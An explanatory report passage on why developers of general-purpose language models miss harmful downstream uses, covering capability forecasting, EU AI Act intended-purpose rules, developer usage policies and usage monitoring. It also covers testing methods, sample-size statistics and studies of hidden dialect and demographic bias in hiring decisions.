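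Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A larger model may give the right option a probability of 0.3, up from 0.2, and still fail because a wrong option has risen to 0.35. On one science exam, the probability of the right answer tracked computing power closely for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the wrong options, this was true of only about 40%. Using a smoother scoring method did not restore the close relationship.

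The payroll clerk's score could depend on the same kind of competition. The model may have given her a six because "six" was slightly more likely than "seven" as the next word. A small change in a later version could make "seven" more likely, and the manager would then see her CV. A forecast of the model's general ability would not predict this.

A model's abilities also depend on its training data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on earlier work which found that models trained on the same data to the same loss, a measure of how well they predict text, end up with the same abilities, even when nobody could have listed those abilities beforehand. Models trained on different data can still differ in ability when their loss is equal. Berti and colleagues describe two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that researchers trained further in another language, one with some English mixed in. The two versions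 predicted text in that language almost equally well, but their test scores differed by up to seven percentage points.

Fine-tuning adds more variation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models pre-trained with similar amounts of computing power can perform very differently afterwards. It therefore estimates roughly the best score a given amount of computing power can yield, rather than any one model's score.

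Studying a model's internals during training may give earlier warning of new abilities, and this research offers the best support for the idea that opacity of mechanism hinders developers. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined copies of small public models saved at successive points in training. The models quickly went from being unable to continue a repeated random sequence to doing it well. One saved copy earlier, the activity of a component that attends to the previous word had risen to about ten times its starting level, while the ability was still close to zero.

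*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the hope that research of this kind will let developers anticipate when whole classes of abilities are likely to appear. The 2026 experiment falls far short of that. Its largest model had 410 million parameters, and earlier research had already identified both the ability and the component that comes before it. A developer would need similar knowledge about the ability to judge job applicants before it could watch for that ability in training.

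Most of these forecasts concern tests that already exist. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used models' release dates to predict how people would rate the models, and those ratings to predict scores on three benchmarks in software, cybersecurity and AI research. Ganguli and colleagues had made a similar forecast for film recommendations. Their larger models guessed people's film ratings more accurately than the smaller ones, and by extending that trend they estimated that a model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised systems. They could make that forecast because they had already thought of film recommendations as a use, and none of these methods would have given them that idea.

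### Why transparent tools also have unplanned uses

Generality would lead to unplanned uses even if developers understood their models perfectly. The makers of a spreadsheet program can know what every line of its code does and still not foresee that a head teacher will plan a timetable with it, or that a benefits office will use it to calculate average incomes. The range of uses depends on who has the program and what they need. By contrast, nobody can explain how the council's letter-sorting model works, but the software around it leaves it few possible uses.

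Opacity probably does cause developers to miss some uses, because it is harder to guess what people will do with a model without knowing what it is good at. Users may discover a skill, tell others about it, and start a use that the developer would have expected if it had known about the skill. But this doesn't explain the uses in hiring, policing and social services very well. Screening CVs, drafting police reports and summarising case notes mostly involve reading and writing text, which is what developers sell these models to do.

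People can also use a model for a task it cannot do, as the garden-centre chain may have done. If the developer had examined the model's internals and found no ability to tell a good payroll clerk from a bad one, it would have had good reason to warn employers, but no reason to think that they would not try to use the model for hiring.

Opacity of use can't explain why developers miss some uses, because the term only means that they don't know about those uses. It also has nothing to do with the model's internals, and developers could reduce it with customer records, logs and a few phone calls.

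Language models differ from spreadsheets in an important way, because a developer has to run the model to find out how it will treat a case. If the makers of a spreadsheet program learn that a benefits office is averaging incomes, they can work out the formula's result for any claimant. A developer who learns that employers are scoring CVs with its language model cannot work out beforehand how the model will treat a two-year gap, or whether it will treat a gap spent nursing a parent differently from one spent travelling.

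### What developers can foresee without looking inside

Hiring and criminal justice were predictable as broad categories of use. Ganguli and colleagues picked recidivism prediction in 2022 because it was already controversial. Kolt's article on the risks of systems like ChatGPT mentions discriminatory hiring algorithms in its opening pages. Employers, police forces and welfare agencies handle huge numbers of documents, and many had bought software to score people long before ChatGPT. A developer could work this out from the news without knowing anything about its model's weights. Developers must also have anticipated the uses they prohibit in their published lists.

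This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' view that developers will find many final uses hard or impossible to foresee, because "hiring" is a broad category. It covers both drafting a job advertisement, which is unlikely to hurt anyone much, and hiding every applicant who scores below seven, which may hurt many people. A developer needs more detail than that to choose a test or write a useful warning.

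The details the developer lacks are facts about the deployer, such as what instructions it adds, where it sets the cut-off and whether a manager ever looks at the rejected CVs. A complete explanation of the model's internals would not reveal any of them. The developer could learn many of them from its customers or from somebody who has worked in recruitment. Whether it is legally expected to ask depends on the legal meaning of "foreseeable".

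The second premise is therefore too broad. If the developer never imagined that a chain of garden centres would screen applicants with its model, the likely reasons are the model's generality, the distance between the two companies, and perhaps a lack of curiosity. Opacity instead explains why even a developer that had foreseen this use could not have known, without trying it, that the model would give the payroll clerk a six, or how heavily an instruction to favour recent experience would count against people who had been carers.

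The same distinction applies to the recidivism experiment. Developers could have guessed, without understanding a model's weights, that somebody might ask a language model who would reoffend. It would have been much harder to predict that adding the defendant's race to the description would raise the ratio of false positive rates from 1.5 to 2.21. The premise is defensible if it means that opacity keeps developers from knowing in advance how their models will behave in some of the uses people find for them.

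## Intended, foreseeable and unforeseen uses

The EU's AI Act gives "foreseeable" a legal meaning that depends on a system's intended purpose. In the European Commission's online copy, *Article 3* defines this purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions the provider has in mind. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents are the evidence of that purpose. A provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, so it can be a developer or a vendor. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

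"Misuse" here need not involve bad intent, so it includes a manager asking a translation app whether a contract is fair. The test also concerns how people behave, so a developer can't use the fact that nobody can interpret its model's weights as an excuse. The Act does not define "reasonably", so regulators and courts must decide how much a developer should know about fields such as recruitment.

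A use is unforeseen if the developer did not expect it. It was still foreseeable if a more careful developer would have expected it.

Uses can also widen gradually, which people often call function creep. The personnel manager at the garden-centre chain might start by having a chatbot tidy job advertisements. In spring there are too many CVs to read, so the manager has it summarise them. By autumn it is scoring them, and then someone hides the low-scoring CVs to save time. Nobody at the chain decided to automate hiring, so there was no obvious moment to test the model or ask the developer about it.

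### A purpose for a product meant for almost anything

The idea of an intended purpose comes from EU product safety law, where it works well. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer must meet one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. Purpose also determines whether a product is good enough. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony sold for competitions because it was two centimetres taller than advertised, which made it too tall to enter them.

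The AI Act adopts this approach and defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. An assistant that might draft a speech or rank job applicants has no obvious standard to meet, much like a fabric that might go into a road, a dam or a dress. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, ten months after GPT-3 came out, but lawmakers added provisions on general-purpose AI only late in the process, once ChatGPT had made this gap obvious.

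Before general-purpose models, "model and use were effectively one and the same", according to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes describing the model separately from its use, and distinguishing the use case, the use and the context. A use case is a broad domain, such as hiring and promotion. A use is a specific problem, such as analysing videos of job interviews. The context, which is mostly up to the deployer, is who works with the model, who receives the output and what they incorporate it into.

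Lawyers have disagreed about what this means for chatbots. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance argues that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it, unless the provider's documents mention the use. According to the article, regulators might also argue that a provider whose acceptable-use policy includes a high-risk use has acknowledged it as one of the system's functions. On either view, a provider would do best to forbid such uses or not mention them. Some providers had already begun to forbid them in their licence terms.

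The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make that tactic harder. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts the exclusion. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and notes that many providers advertise uses in recruitment and public-sector decisions. The May 2026 text is a consultation draft, the guidelines are not binding, and the rules for these uses do not apply until 2 December 2027.

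The draft would also treat few uses of a chatbot as foreseeable misuse. Misuse has to fall outside the intended purpose, and the draft counts a foreseeable high-risk use as part of that purpose unless the provider has clearly excluded it everywhere. Scoring CVs could therefore be an intended use of one company's chatbot and a misuse of another's, even if both run on the same model.

### What developers rule out in advance

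Developers' usage policies are the best public record of the uses they expected. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) on 12 November.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and dismissal | No automated high-stakes actions without human review | A qualified person must review recommendations to screen, rank, promote or dismiss people |
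| Public benefits | The same rule, for "essential government services" | The same review, except for decisions wholly in the person's favour |
| Police work | Only with OpenAI's approval, and with human review of high-stakes actions | No making or suggesting decisions to investigate, charge or arrest |
| Telling the affected person | No such rule in the policy | Required for hiring, dismissal and benefits |

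Anthropic's employment rules now apply more broadly. Its 2025 update limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reach consumers, which excluded dealings between businesses. The payroll clerk's score went only to her prospective employer, so those rules probably would not have covered it. The current rules apply to anyone who uses the model to screen candidates. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the year's changes as clarifications, but that description understates this change.

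Anthropic's policy exempts internal drafting, summarising and analysis that is not itself the final recommendation. A summary of a social worker's case notes would normally be exempt, even if a decision about a child later depends on something the summary left out. In the payroll clerk's case, the eighty-word summary looks exempt, but the score that kept her CV from the manager does not. A police force that wants to use OpenAI's models to draft reports from body-camera audio would need the company's approval. Under Anthropic's policy, the exemption seems to depend on whether the draft suggests a decision, such as whom to charge.

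Other large developers have named some of the same areas in less detail. Google's policy of December 2024 bans automated decisions that damage people's rights without human supervision, in areas such as employment and social welfare. In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers required human oversight of decisions with serious consequences for a person's legal position, finances or job prospects, and barred American police departments from using the services it covered for facial recognition. Meta's policy for Llama 4, which the company released for anyone to download in April 2025, bans discrimination in employment and economic benefits but does not require human review.

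A developer that names a use in its policy can't later claim that the use was unforeseen. But it may not have thought about the use in any depth, because a lawyer can copy a list of sensitive areas from a statute. OpenAI, for instance, bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", wording close to a prohibition in the AI Act. Because the ban says "solely", a user could argue that it doesn't cover the prompts in the recidivism experiment, which also included earlier convictions.

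According to the changelog at the end of OpenAI's policy, companies that built applications on its models once had to submit them for review and, until 25 October 2022, wait for approval. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring companies to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. The current policy requires approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, but not for a company that only builds a model into its own product. A recruitment vendor could therefore launch its software without telling OpenAI what the software does. Reviewing every application would be slow and expensive now that so many companies build on these models, but OpenAI's choice not to do so causes some of the opacity about how its models are used.

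### What developers can see afterwards

Developers now learn about many uses by analysing conversations. Anthropic described its main tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. Analysts can study the groups without reading the conversations. The largest group in a million conversations from the consumer versions of Claude, about 10% of them, concerned building web and mobile applications.

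Clio can detect uses that nobody thought of beforehand, which is an advantage over a test that somebody has to design. But it discards very small groups to protect privacy, so it is poorly suited to spotting a harmful use while only a few people are trying it.

Rare uses are easier to find when the developer knows what to look for. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke its election rules appeared in about 0.002%, or at most about five conversations. Anthropic could presumably search in the same way for managers who ask whom to dismiss.

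Anthropic's Economic Index covers work in general, matching people's requests to a US government list of roughly 20,000 work tasks. It began in February 2025 with about four million conversations, and computing tasks made up 37% of that first sample. In September 2025 the Index added business traffic, in which customers' own programs send text to the model. In 77% of that traffic, the customer handed the model a task to complete with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of conversations on the consumer app. Studies of consumer conversations may therefore overstate how closely people supervise the models.

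OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming published a study of ChatGPT in September 2025. They used automated classifiers on about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so that no researcher had to read them. By the end of the period, about 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages. About two-thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate, criticise or otherwise work on text that the user had supplied. Some of that text may well have been about other people, but the categories do not show how much. The study covered only consumer accounts, not the versions that OpenAI sells to organisations.

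These studies would have revealed little about the payroll clerk's application. Her CV reached the model through the vendor's software, so a study of consumer accounts would not include it. A study of business traffic might, unless the developer kept no logs under its contract with the vendor. If the vendor had downloaded a model and run it on its own computers, the developer would have seen nothing. Even a complete log would not show what happened after the model produced the summary and the six.

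In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting, a system for collecting reports of harm after a model's release. These reports could cover events missing from developers' logs. But someone must first notice the harm and connect it with a model, which is difficult for the clerk, who has only a polite email.

### Use that the employer doesn't know about

Deployers may know as little as developers about how their staff use chatbots. In a survey published in January 2024, Jonathan Bright and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute questioned 938 British professionals in education, health, social work and the emergency services. Of these, 22% were using generative AI at work and 45% knew of its use in their field, but only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance on it. The figures show that staff were using generative AI before many workplaces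 had clear rules, but not how much of this use employers had approved.

In a survey of about 2,000 British employees that Microsoft commissioned in 2025, 71% said they had used consumer AI tools at work without their employer's approval, and 51% said they still did so every week. The sample was not limited to the public sector, so the rate among social workers or police officers could be quite different. The finding also gives employers a reason to buy approved tools, which Microsoft sells.

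Unapproved use of AI can be easier for an affected person to discover than for the employer. The article in CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant, Copilot, but one employee does it anyway. Management may not know. A rejected applicant could then use European data protection law to request the information the company holds about the application, and learn that an AI system was involved. By then, the employee might already have changed the system's intended purpose and therefore the company's legal duties.

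Employers can write policies and train their staff, as lawyers in the article say companies are doing. But a ban alone may make matters worse if staff switch to personal accounts that the employer cannot monitor.

### Three questions to ask of any case

When someone comes to harm through a general-purpose model, three questions help to establish how much opacity had to do with it:

1. Did the developer foresee this kind of use?
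2. Could the developer see the use happening?
3. Would insight into the model's workings have prevented the harm?

The third question is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that didn't happen, and it is easy to say yes too quickly. If an ordinary test would have exposed the fault, the failure to run it is at least as good an explanation as the model's opacity.

Suppose the manager of a furniture warehouse has to cut one of eleven jobs. He opens a chatbot on his personal account, pastes in a year of notes from his meetings with staff and asks who contributes least. The model names a forklift driver with nine absences in the notes. The absences were for dialysis. The driver had explained this in the corridor, but the manager had never written it down. The manager finds the answer sensible and dismisses the driver.

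Developers have foreseen this kind of use. OpenAI's policy covers high-stakes decisions in employment, and Anthropic's explicitly includes dismissing a worker. The manager could claim that he provided the human review OpenAI requires, because he read the answer before acting on it. Anthropic also requires that the reviewer have the training or experience to evaluate the output and that the driver be told AI was involved. Developers could not have foreseen the conversation in the corridor, but they could have foreseen that a manager's notes would be incomplete and trained the model to ask what was missing before it named anyone.

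The developer could have seen part of what happened, because the conversation took place on a consumer app. An automated filter might have flagged it, or a study might have counted it among requests about staff appraisals. But the developer would have seen only the question and the answer, not whether the manager followed the advice. His employer, which had never approved the account, would have seen even less.

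Understanding how the model worked would probably not have saved the driver's job. A full explanation would have shown that his absences counted heavily against him, which anyone could have guessed from the notes. The manager knew the decisive fact, which the model lacked. The harm came mainly from the manager's carelessness, though the product's ability to answer almost any question contributed.

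Suppose instead that the notes did mention the dialysis, and that the model tended to mark down anyone with a health condition while giving other reasons. A developer that understood the model's workings might have found and corrected this tendency before the manager opened the chatbot. It might also have found the tendency by running sets of staff notes with and without the medical details and comparing the answers. In that case, both opacity and the failure to make this comparison would have contributed to the dismissal.

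## Testing a model whose uses are not fixed in advance

People may not need to know how a model works if they can find out how it behaves by testing it. The council in the earlier example could not explain its letter-sorting model, but it knew how often the model chose the wrong department. If employers, police forces and social services can also measure how often their models are wrong, not knowing how the models work matters much less, and any harm is more likely to come from a failure to test them.

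### The case for testing

Doctors have long used treatments without understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before learning its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. They justify these treatments with evidence from patients, ideally from randomised trials. Relying on a plausible explanation instead has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong.

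In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) make a related argument about the law. They accept that people can learn what an algorithm will do only by running it, not by reading its code. But an investigator can change one fact about a job applicant, run the algorithm again and see whether the decision changes. A manager who rejects an applicant may lie about the reason or not know it, and can't be tested in the same way because they would remember the first CV.

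Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind algorithms that learn from past cases to predict one outcome, such as a salesperson's revenue. They want investigators to experiment with the algorithm and to examine how people built it, including the training data and the outcome they chose to predict. For the payroll clerk's score, investigators can only experiment, because nobody chose a measure of a good payroll clerk and neither the vendor nor the garden-centre chain has seen the training data.

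The medical comparison is also limited, because a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses to test. Trials test a drug on people with a particular condition, and aspirin's success against pain is no evidence that it treats depression.

A test can also mislead if it doesn't match the use. Researchers once trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. In the records, these patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The predictions would therefore have passed a test on held-back cases. But a hospital that used them to decide whom to send home would have put people with asthma in danger.

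### A target, a scope and a repeatable result

Wang and colleagues identify three properties that make tests of task-specific systems informative. The tests have a clear target because the developer trained the system to predict a particular thing. They have a bounded scope because the system accepts only certain inputs for a known purpose. They are repeatable because anyone using the same cases and measure should get the same result.

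General-purpose models are trained to predict the next word, but employers have no interest in that task, so developers test broad abilities such as reasoning, usually with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues call the link between such scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". The range of possible inputs is also unlimited. Tests are harder to repeat because the results depend on the prompt and any fine-tuning, so two vendors could test the same model on the same CVs and correctly report different results.

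Wang and colleagues conclude that testing the model alone cannot reveal concrete harms, because those depend on the model and its application together. This is a good reason not to rely on the developer's tests, but it does not rule out relying on a deployer's. The council's test of its letter-sorting model had all three properties. A deployer can often recover them by settling on a specific use, but then it has to do work that it may have bought a general-purpose model to avoid, as when someone at the council had to sort 5,000 letters by hand.

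Developers can't do this work for every deployer. Raman and colleagues point out that tests before release depend on assumptions about what users will do, and may miss harm to groups the tests left out. Tests after release can use real requests, but by then the model may already be affecting people. They recommend combining several kinds of test, including benchmarks, outside audits and incident reports.

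### When the output is prose

Relins and Birks argue that accuracy no longer has a fixed meaning when a model writes text. A risk score can be wrong, but a summary of a witness statement can omit the one detail that matters and overemphasize another even when every sentence in it is true. They cite an experiment with computer code, which ought to be the easiest kind of text to check. Programs that passed the automatic checks were still often unfit for use.

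Relins and Birks make a similar argument about bias. A police report might describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". No error rate would reveal this, and a force may not have the staff to read thousands of reports closely enough to notice. They conclude that official guidance telling police forces to have experts evaluate these models calls on "expertise that does not yet exist".

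Testers can count some of the faults in a model's prose. A social services department could take 300 case files and ask two experienced social workers to list the facts that a summary of each file must include, such as injuries and earlier referrals. If 12 of the model's 300 summaries left out a listed fact, the omission rate would be 4%, and the true rate would plausibly lie between about 2% and 7%. The department could also check for loaded language by changing only the family's ethnicity in the notes and counting how often "aggressive" appears in each set of summaries.

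These counts would miss misleading emphasis and any fault that nobody had thought to list. The department would still learn far more from them than from the model's score on a law exam.

### How many decisions a test takes

Even a yes-or-no decision can take a lot of testing. Suppose the recruitment vendor wants to know whether its software treats men and women alike, and that it actually passes 30% of men and 28% of women on to the employer. Across 100,000 women, that difference would cost 2,000 of them a chance. The standard formula for the number of applicants needed in each group is:

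n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. With rates of 0.30 and 0.28, the test needs about 8,000 men and 8,000 women.

That result would apply to one kind of job, one prompt and one version of the model. If the vendor handles five kinds of job, uses four prompts and has customers on three versions, it needs 60 such tests, which together require nearly a million decisions. It should also expect about three false alarms among the 60 tests even if the software treats men and women identically. A threshold strict enough to make any false alarm unlikely would raise the number of decisions above two million.

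Large gaps are much easier to find. If the rates were 30% and 20%, fewer than 300 applicants per group would be enough, so the model's opacity would be a weak excuse for a vendor that missed the gap.

The vendor could also run each CV twice, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's. If only the man's version got through in 3% of pairs and only the woman's in 1%, about 780 pairs would be enough to detect the two-point gap, and all 60 tests would take fewer than 100,000 decisions. The tests would need more pairs if the model often gave different answers to the same CV.

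But this method tests only the effect of the name. If the software marks down career gaps and more women than men have them, both versions of a CV lose the same marks and the test shows no difference. To detect this disadvantage to women, the vendor needs real applications and has to know which came from women. Raman and colleagues want deployers to collect such information, but warn that it can expose some people, such as noncitizens, to surveillance.

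### Passing direct tests and failing indirect ones

Models can pass a test that names a group but fail one that only hints at the group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) studied African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a translation into standard American English, and a second set of unpaired tweets. One tweet starts "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation starts "I am so happy".

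The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to words like "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the most recent being GPT-4.

When the researchers asked about jobs, the models linked African American English with less prestigious work. Cook, soldier and guard were among the occupations they associated with it most, and psychologist, professor and economist were among those they associated with it least. The researchers also described imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was described as guilty of first-degree murder, they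 chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

These figures show that dialect alone can change a model's answer. They do not predict what would happen in a real trial, because no court decides a case on one tweet. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

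When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the adjectives the models favoured most were all positive, such as "brilliant", but in the dialect test they were all negative. To measure the effect of training on human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had not had that training. They rated the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For direct questions, the average was 0.2 for GPT-3 and 1.0 for GPT-3.5. For the dialect test, it was −1.1 and −1.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison shows only that the training improved the direct answers and left the hidden prejudice much as it was. It does not support the statement Hofmann and colleagues make at one point, that models trained on human feedback show stronger hidden prejudice.

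Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split with a different method. They first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests, and it did well on all of them. For example, when questions did not contain enough information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time. They then tested eight models, including GPT-4, for 21 stereotypes with two indirect methods, using 33,600 different prompts.

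The first method was a word test in which the model received a shuffled list of words, some about weddings and some about offices, and had to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of wedding words given to Julia plus the share of office words given to Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype. In one response about race, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

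The second method tested decisions by having the model write short profiles of a Black candidate and a white candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test. They refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word tests.

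GPT-4 was less biased when asked about one person at a time. When the question was whether a female student should study science, its answer was yes 91% of the time. This suggests that recruitment software may be fairer if it scores each CV separately than if it ranks applicants against one another, although one experiment is weak evidence for a general design rule.

Bai and colleagues also found that GPT-4 tended to make more biased decisions when its word-test score was higher. But they put both tasks in the same prompt, so the word list may have influenced the decision that followed. They acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the word tests, which makes them less like decisions in ordinary use. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a commentary on an earlier version of the work, adds that the size of such effects depends on which prompts the researchers sample.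 Because there is no agreed standard for choosing prompts, researchers can fairly easily find a large effect.

Both teams found the bias by testing and needed no access to GPT-4's internals, though their studies are sometimes taken as proof that opaque models cannot be tested effectively. Developers could have run the same experiments. Hofmann and colleagues think the usual tests overlooked hidden prejudice because few people in the field were aware of it.

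Understanding a model's internals could still help testers decide what to look for. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, argue that training models to behave acceptably can increase hidden bias by making them less likely to detect that a text concerns race. When a model doesn't detect this, whatever it learned about avoiding racist answers may not take effect. A developer who knew this would have a reason to test with dialects and other indirect cues to race.

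### Whether newer models do better

Several teams ran similar tests in 2026, with mixed results. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave Bai and colleagues' word test to newer models, comparing models that answered immediately with models that reasoned first. They used 15 of the stereotypes and ran each test 50 times.

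| Models | Average bias, answering at once | Average bias, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta: Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Bias was much lower with reasoning in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and almost unchanged in the other two. The OpenAI figures compare two separate models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. With Claude, Apsel and Jones changed only a setting, which makes the difference easier to attribute to reasoning. So a vendor who tests Claude with reasoning on, then turns it off to save money, can no longer rely on the test.

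Comparing people side by side also seems to increase bias in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate Hofmann and colleagues' 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions more negatively, and the gap in ratings grew when both versions appeared together. The pattern was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

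Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, which does not fit the earlier finding that models do well when race is explicit. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports a similar result. All seven models tested linked Straattaal words with names that suggest a migration background, most strongly in larger, newer models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1. The link grew stronger still when the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups. It may partly reflect knowledge of who speaks Straattaal, which is not in itself prejudice against them.

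Other studies found the original pattern. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when answering direct questions, but in most cases paired negative words with "transgender" in the word test. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) replaced labels such as "Muslim" with descriptions such as "prays five times a day". Among models whose weights are public, bias was more than six times as high with the descriptions as with the labels when the text gave no basis for an answer. Showing the models examples of good answers cut the hidden bias by 79%, but bias about caste remained four times as high as bias of any other kind.

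Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 were about a year old in November 2026, so these results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform. An employer using one of the newer models would have to run the tests again.

### What an average leaves out

Models also differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that the model answered wrongly rather than declined to answer. In its results from October and November 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%.

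A council choosing a model to answer residents' questions about benefits should care about a spread that wide, and it can compare the models without understanding how they work. But the rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so it is not the chance that a given answer is wrong. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest. The first gives five wrong answers and the second about seven, despite the first model's far higher guessing rate. The second also leaves 53 questions unanswered.

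These averages are even less informative about summarising a CV or a case file, because the firm's questions test a model's recall of facts, whereas a summary should use only what is in the document. The recruitment vendor could measure fabrication in its own product by taking 200 CVs, deleting the date on which each applicant's last job ended, and prompting the model for that date. If the model gave a date unsupported by the text for ten of the CVs, its fabrication rate for this kind of detail would be about 5%.

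## Employment: hiring, sorting and dismissal

Employers can use a general-purpose model at nearly every stage of employment, including to write job advertisements, score CVs, interview applicants, summarise appraisals and suggest which posts to cut. The recruitment platform Talenteria says on its website that it uses OpenAI's technology to write job descriptions and emails, run a chatbot and make the first assessment of candidates, according to Privacy International's investigation *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026).

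It is hard to tell how many employers use general-purpose models in hiring. Privacy International repeats an estimate that 90% of employers use some kind of automated system to rank or filter applicants, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar figure for the United States, but both figures cover any hiring algorithm. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that the job sites LinkedIn and Indeed, which process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, have deployed systems built on language models, so use is probably widespread.

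### Audits that disagree

Most audits of these models copy an experiment that economists have long run on human employers. Researchers apply for jobs with made-up CVs that are nearly identical except for the applicant's name, then count the replies. One American study sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

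In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a version of this experiment on 14 language models. They invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and gave each model 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model saw one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. A larger set of pairs tested for gender bias. The gaps below are in percentage points.

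| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favouring white names | 1.92, favouring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | 5.80, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favouring Black names | 2.12, favouring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | no clear gap | no clear gap |

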